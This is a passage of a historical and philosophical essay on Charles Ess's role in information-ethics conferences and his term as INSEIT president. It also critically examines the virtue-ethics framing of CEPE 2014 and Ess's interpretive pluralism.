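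Wong turned to Confucian thought, in which a person exists through relationships and has duties attached to social roles. This idea fits a social network profile that many people write together. But his abstract doesn't say what the duties are, and "friend" on a social network can mean anyone from a sister to a stranger. He offered the Confucian approach as a complement to individual control, which suited Ess's interest in ethics across cultures.

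### Was the turn a revolution?

Israel Belfer, of Bar-Ilan University, asked whether the computational turn amounted to a scientific revolution. He used Ian Hacking's idea of a "style of reasoning", a general way of doing science such as experiment, classification or statistics. A new style brings new kinds of statement and new objects of study, and society changes along with it. Silvan Schweber and Matthias Wächter had already suggested that computer modelling was such a style. Belfer extended the claim to all science that relies on information as a measurable quantity.

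Belfer's evidence came from physics. Jacob Bekenstein's work on black holes linked their entropy to information, and the later "holographic principle" describes physical reality as encoded on a surface. John Wheeler went furthest with "It from Bit", the idea that every physical object is fundamentally informational. Nobody could state some of these theories without the vocabulary of information, which supports Belfer's argument. It is less clear that physicists now have a new way of finding out whether a theory is true, since they still rely on mathematics and experiment. Bynum gave his award lecture on the same physics and urged philosophers to rethink cause, possibility and being in response.

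Smaller claims for the computational turn are easier to check. Bert Baumgaertner, of the University of California, Davis, used an imaginary program to explain why philosophers so rarely manage to define a concept such as knowledge. One algorithm sorts cases by whether they fall under the concept, and a second queries the first and tries to write down its rule. This can work if the concept is fixed. But if each question about a borderline case shifts the border a little, the second algorithm can never confirm that it has the right rule, even when it does. Psychological experiments suggest that people's judgements do shift with the order of the examples. Baumgaertner's result depends on how much they shift, and the problem would be much smaller if the border soon stopped moving.

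Javier Blanco and three colleagues at the National University of Córdoba, in Argentina, took up an old question in the philosophy of computer science, whether everything computes, even a rock. They defined an interpreter as a function *i*: *P* → *B*, which assigns a behaviour in the set *B* to each program in the set *P*. A physical object realises the interpreter if it reliably produces the behaviour *i*(*p*) when given the program *p*. On this definition, an object is a computer only in relation to a set of programs and behaviours. A rock may pass through many states, but nobody can program it to do anything interesting.

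### From abstracts to articles

Some of this work reached journals quickly. In her abstract on warfare by means of information technology, Taddeo argued that just war theory assumes violence and therefore handles bloodless cyberattacks badly. The theory permits war only as a last resort, yet an early cyberattack might prevent a bloodier conflict. It also protects civilians, but to identify those fighting from their homes, a state might have to put everyone under surveillance. Her article on information warfare appeared online on 28 July 2011, three weeks after the conference. She must have written most of it beforehand, so the discussion in Aarhus can have had little effect on it.

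Vallor's paper came out the same year in *Philosophy & Technology*, which also published Taddeo's. Asaro made his argument again in 2012, in an *International Review of the Red Cross* article that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The article reached readers in humanitarian law whom a computing conference would not have. Beavers's chapter on ethical nihilism appeared in *Robot Ethics*, a collection from MIT Press.

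## What did Ess do as president of INSEIT?

Ess became president of INSEIT in 2012, the year after the Aarhus conference, and most of his visible work as president was again on conferences. He chaired the society's 2014 meeting in Paris and was still president in 2015, when INSEIT and IACAP held their first joint meeting.

### What the office involved

Under the *Bylaws of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology*, the president can do little alone. The president appoints an executive director but needs the approval of most of the elected board. The president, the director and five board members form an executive committee, which sets the dues and appoints directors for each conference. The president also announces the society's meetings at least three months ahead. Terms lasted three years at first and four from 2003, with a limit of two consecutive terms. Ess served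 one four-year term, as Moor and Tavani had.

The president also sits on the three-person committee that considers nominations for the Weizenbaum Award, a $500 prize that INSEIT gives every two years for work in information and computer ethics. It commemorates Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became a critic of artificial intelligence.

Tavani's letter in INSEIT's summer 2008 newsletter gives an idea of what a president could do. He reported that the board had created this award and started a fellowship programme with senior members as mentors. Taddeo was one of the first four fellows, and she was president of IACAP by the 2015 joint conference. The evidence for Ess's term is mainly conference announcements, so it is hard to tell which of the board's decisions were his idea.

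INSEIT's board gained members with ties to IACAP while Ess was president. *Elections Results* (2014) announced three new members, Anthony Beavers, Michael Nagenborg and Judith Simon. Beavers had been IACAP's president until 2013, and Simon had chaired a track at Aarhus. Elizabeth Buchanan, a director since 2006, stepped down in 2015. The board made Maria Bottis sole director at its meeting on 22 June, the opening day of the Delaware conference.

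### CEPE 2014 in Paris

CEPE usually met every two years, but in Ess's term it met three years in a row, in Lisbon in 2013, Paris in 2014 and Delaware in 2015. The extra meeting was the one in Paris, which INSEIT held with ETHICOMP, the computer ethics conference series that Rogerson and Bynum had begun in 1995.

A call in February 2013 set deadlines of 31 March for expressions of interest and 31 May for full proposals. Ess received both as conference chair. These were probably offers to host the event, since the committee did not yet include its two French members. CERNA, a French commission on the ethics of research in digital science and technology, eventually hosted it at Les Cordeliers, a former convent.

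The organisers' notices give different dates for CEPE and ETHICOMP 2014. Ess's call for papers put their shared day on "Wednesday, July 25", but 25 July 2014 was a Friday. A notice from Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, which Hamon (2013) forwarded to a mailing list in *Appel*, gives 23 to 25 June for CEPE and 25 to 27 June for ETHICOMP, so the shared day was Wednesday 25 June. In *Deadline extension*, Ess (2013) also mistakenly gave ETHICOMP's dates for CEPE.

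The shared day was about gender and technology, and the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on computers and society co-sponsored it.

Ess shared the work with five others on the committee. Shalini Kesar of Southern Utah University was programme chair, and Bernd Carsten Stahl of De Montfort University represented ETHICOMP as chair of its steering committee. The other three were Buchanan, Ganascia, and Max Dauchet of a computer science laboratory in Lille.

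### The argument from Wiener to virtue ethics

The theme was "Well-Being, Flourishing, and ICTs" (information and communication technologies). The call, which also survives as the Society for the Philosophy of Information's *CEPE 2014*, argues that in 1950 Norbert Wiener judged the new computers by whether they would help human beings to flourish, which is the standard of virtue ethics. It adds that networks have since led people to understand themselves increasingly through their ties to others, and that virtue ethics begins from such relational selves. The call therefore describes Wiener's framework as "profoundly prescient" and implies that virtue ethics suits the ethics of ICTs. The whole committee issued the call, but Ess probably wrote this part, since he connects Wiener with virtue ethics in much the same way in his own work.

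The claim about Wiener is partly right. *The Human Use of Human Beings* treats the full development of human abilities as a measure of a good society. But utilitarians also care about well-being, and Wiener also appeals to equality and freedom, which a Kantian could accept just as easily. The version of the call that Ess posted to AoIR's mailing list describes well-being and flourishing as the "defining" norms of virtue ethics, while the Society for the Philosophy of Information's copy uses the weaker word "core", which is easier to defend.

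The claim about networks is psychological, and the call offers no evidence for it. Wong's example from Aarhus, a Facebook profile that a person's friends help to write, supports it. But social networks also encourage people to promote themselves and count their followers, which looks more like individualism. Aristotle thought human beings were social by nature. If he was right, networks have only made this easier to see rather than changed people, and the case for virtue ethics never depended on networks.

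Both the ethics of care and many forms of virtue ethics begin from people in relationships, so a relational self is no reason to prefer virtue ethics in particular. Within virtue ethics, Confucian ethics starts with roles such as parent and child, and Aristotle gave two books of his *Nicomachean Ethics* to friendship.

Even if all these claims are true, it does not follow that virtue ethics gives the best answers. If networks had made people more selfish, egoism would fit their new sense of self, but nobody would consider that a reason to adopt it. The call would have a better case with the argument that theories about separate individuals overlook some harms. For example, someone who lets an app copy an address book also gives away other people's details, and asking each user for consent does not protect those people.

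The call also mentions the scandals over surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which were then in the news. The most obvious complaint is that the agency violated people's rights. A virtue ethicist could add that people who expect to be watched become less open with their friends, but this harm seems to be only part of what was wrong with the surveillance.

The organisers did not require anyone to accept the argument. They acknowledged "multiple ethical frameworks" for thinking about the good life and invited papers from a wide range of viewpoints. Still, the question of the good life belongs to virtue ethics, and a contributor who thought ethics was mainly about rights would have had to rephrase it before answering.

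### Ethical pluralism

The call describes virtue ethics as having diverse traditions around the world. This reflects a view Ess had been developing since the late 1990s, that cultures can share an ethical norm while interpreting or applying it differently. He calls this view interpretive *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "towards one".

Ess took the idea from Aristotle's remarks about the word "healthy". An apple is healthy because it helps produce health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. The two meanings differ, but both relate to health. Ess thinks the practices of different cultures can relate to a shared norm in the same way.

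Ess wanted to avoid both ethical monism and relativism. Monists hold that one set of norms is right everywhere and leave no room for variation, and Ess feared that Western designers were already imposing their own values on other cultures through software. Relativists deny that any norm holds across cultures, but Ess objects that they contradict themselves when they demand tolerance from everyone.

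One of his examples came from Dag Elgesem, who had been in the same session as Ess at the 1995 CAP conference. While AoIR was writing its first research ethics guidelines, Elgesem explained that Norway restricted recording in public places much more tightly than the United States did. Ess argued that the two countries share a norm, since both base their rules on what people in public places expect. A researcher can then follow each country's rules without deciding that either set is wrong.

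His example of privacy is harder. Ess says that Germans and Americans protect privacy mainly as an individual right, while in China and Thailand it belongs mainly to the family or group. He holds that both practices still point towards privacy. But a family's privacy doesn't protect a daughter who wants to keep something from her parents, so the shared word may conceal a disagreement about whose interests count.

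Deciding whether two practices really share a norm takes *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Wong objected that relying on this judgement leaves pluralism so open to interpretation that people could use it to justify clear moral wrongs. Ess replied in 2020 that people can misuse any doctrine. States have used just war theory, for instance, to excuse the deaths of civilians it was meant to protect. He added that practical wisdom includes the ability to recognise and correct one's own mistakes. He also accepted that pluralism cannot settle every conflict, and that people must sometimes take a stand on freedom, equality and rights.

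The comparison with just war theory helps Ess only a little. That theory has fairly definite rules, so a critic can say which one a general has broken. Pluralism depends on judgement, so two sensible people may disagree about whether a practice applies a norm or violates it. His concession is the better answer, but it makes pluralism a more modest view, because the commitments to freedom and equality rule out the wrongs and pluralism deals only with the differences that remain.

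The Paris theme fits this view well, with flourishing as the shared norm that different traditions interpret. One of the five suggested topics was global and cultural perspectives on the good life. But there is no mention of pluralism in the call, and an earlier CEPE conference had intercultural ethics as a theme. Three of the other topics (security and cyber-warfare, robots, and social computing) had been tracks at Aarhus, and the last was technology and development.

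### The joint conference in Delaware

The two societies held their joint conference at the University of Delaware from 22 to 25 June 2015. In its announcement, IACAP (2014) said that the problems had become "increasingly complex and interwoven" and needed work across disciplines, and that members of both societies could exchange ideas. INSEIT's *CEPE-IACAP 2015* (2015) gives the same reasons in the same words. Those reasons would have justified a joint meeting in almost any year. There may also have been a practical reason, since many people were active in both societies. In 2014, IACAP opened its own conference in Thessaloniki only five days after ETHICOMP ended in Paris.

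The call drew mostly on IACAP's usual subjects. Thirteen of its 15 topics had been on the list for Thessaloniki, and the other two, automated warfare and the ethics of big data, replaced logic and distance education. Culture appeared only under "Information Culture and Society", which was already one of IACAP's topics. Ess's pluralism therefore had no obvious effect on the programme.

Ess, in *(Early) Registration for CEPE-IACAP 2015 now open*, announced five plenary speakers:

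- Deborah Johnson, who received the Weizenbaum Award
- Frances Grodzinsky of Sacred Heart University, whom INSEIT invited
- Shannon Vallor of Santa Clara University, also at INSEIT's invitation
- William Rapaport of the State University of New York at Buffalo, who received IACAP's Covey Award
- Michael Rescorla of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who received the Simon Award

Ess's notice attributes the Simon Award to INSEIT, but IACAP's *Simon Award 2015* (2015) confirms that it was IACAP's.

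In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) asked whether an algorithm's internal steps are enough to define it, or whether it must also have a purpose in the outside world. The University of Delaware advertised other, more practical talks on drones, self-driving cars and apps that let parents follow their children's movements.

Ess led one of the conference's two partner societies, sat on the 25-member programme committee and sent out the registration notice for the organisers. Thomas Powers, a philosopher who directed Delaware's Center for Science, Ethics and Public Policy, hosted the conference. Taddeo and IACAP's board announced the Simon Award. It is unclear who first suggested that the societies meet together. Ess was well placed to suggest it, but Taddeo also had ties to both societies.

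Powers alone edited the selected papers, which Springer published as *Philosophy and Computing* (2017) in its Philosophical Studies Series. The organisers had planned a volume in Springer's Synthese Library. The book has an introduction and 11 chapters. The earlier chapters are mostly on computation, mind and scientific method, and the later ones are mostly on ethics. Ess does not have a chapter, but all the plenary speakers except Johnson do.

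Two chapters, Vallor's "AI and the Automation of Wisdom" and Grodzinsky's argument that big data "needs the virtues", are close to the Paris theme. This is weak evidence of Ess's influence, though, because before the Delaware meeting Vallor had already discussed robots and virtue at Aarhus and had a forthcoming book on technology and the virtues.

### INSEIT after 2015

Members elected Philip Brey as the next president in October 2015, and he served from 2016 to 2019. The partnership with ETHICOMP continued under him, with another joint conference in 2017 (CEPE/ETHICOMP, *Program for Monday, June 5th*, 2017).

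Keith Miller succeeded Brey in 2020. The second joint conference with IACAP, the Hamburg meeting of July 2021, took place during his first term. It covered the philosophy and ethics of artificial intelligence and, according to INSEIT's *CEPE/IACAP Joint Conference 2021*, was held entirely online. Miller and Steve McKinlay, then IACAP's executive director, gave the welcome address, according to the programme (CEPE/IACAP, 2021).

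The societies made separate plans for 2025. IACAP met in Twente in July. *CEPE 2025 in ROME* (Bottis, 2024) announced a CEPE conference for September at the University of Tor Vergata. Antonio Marturano had proposed Rome as the venue.

INSEIT's *Elections results of February 2025* (2025) reports that members re-elected Miller as president and elected Marturano and Wong to the board. Miller is the first INSEIT president to win a second term, which must be his last consecutive one if the bylaws' term limit still applies. INSEIT's *Call for Nominations for the 2027 Weizenbaum Award* (2026) lists Turku, Finland, as the site of the next CEPE, in May 2027.
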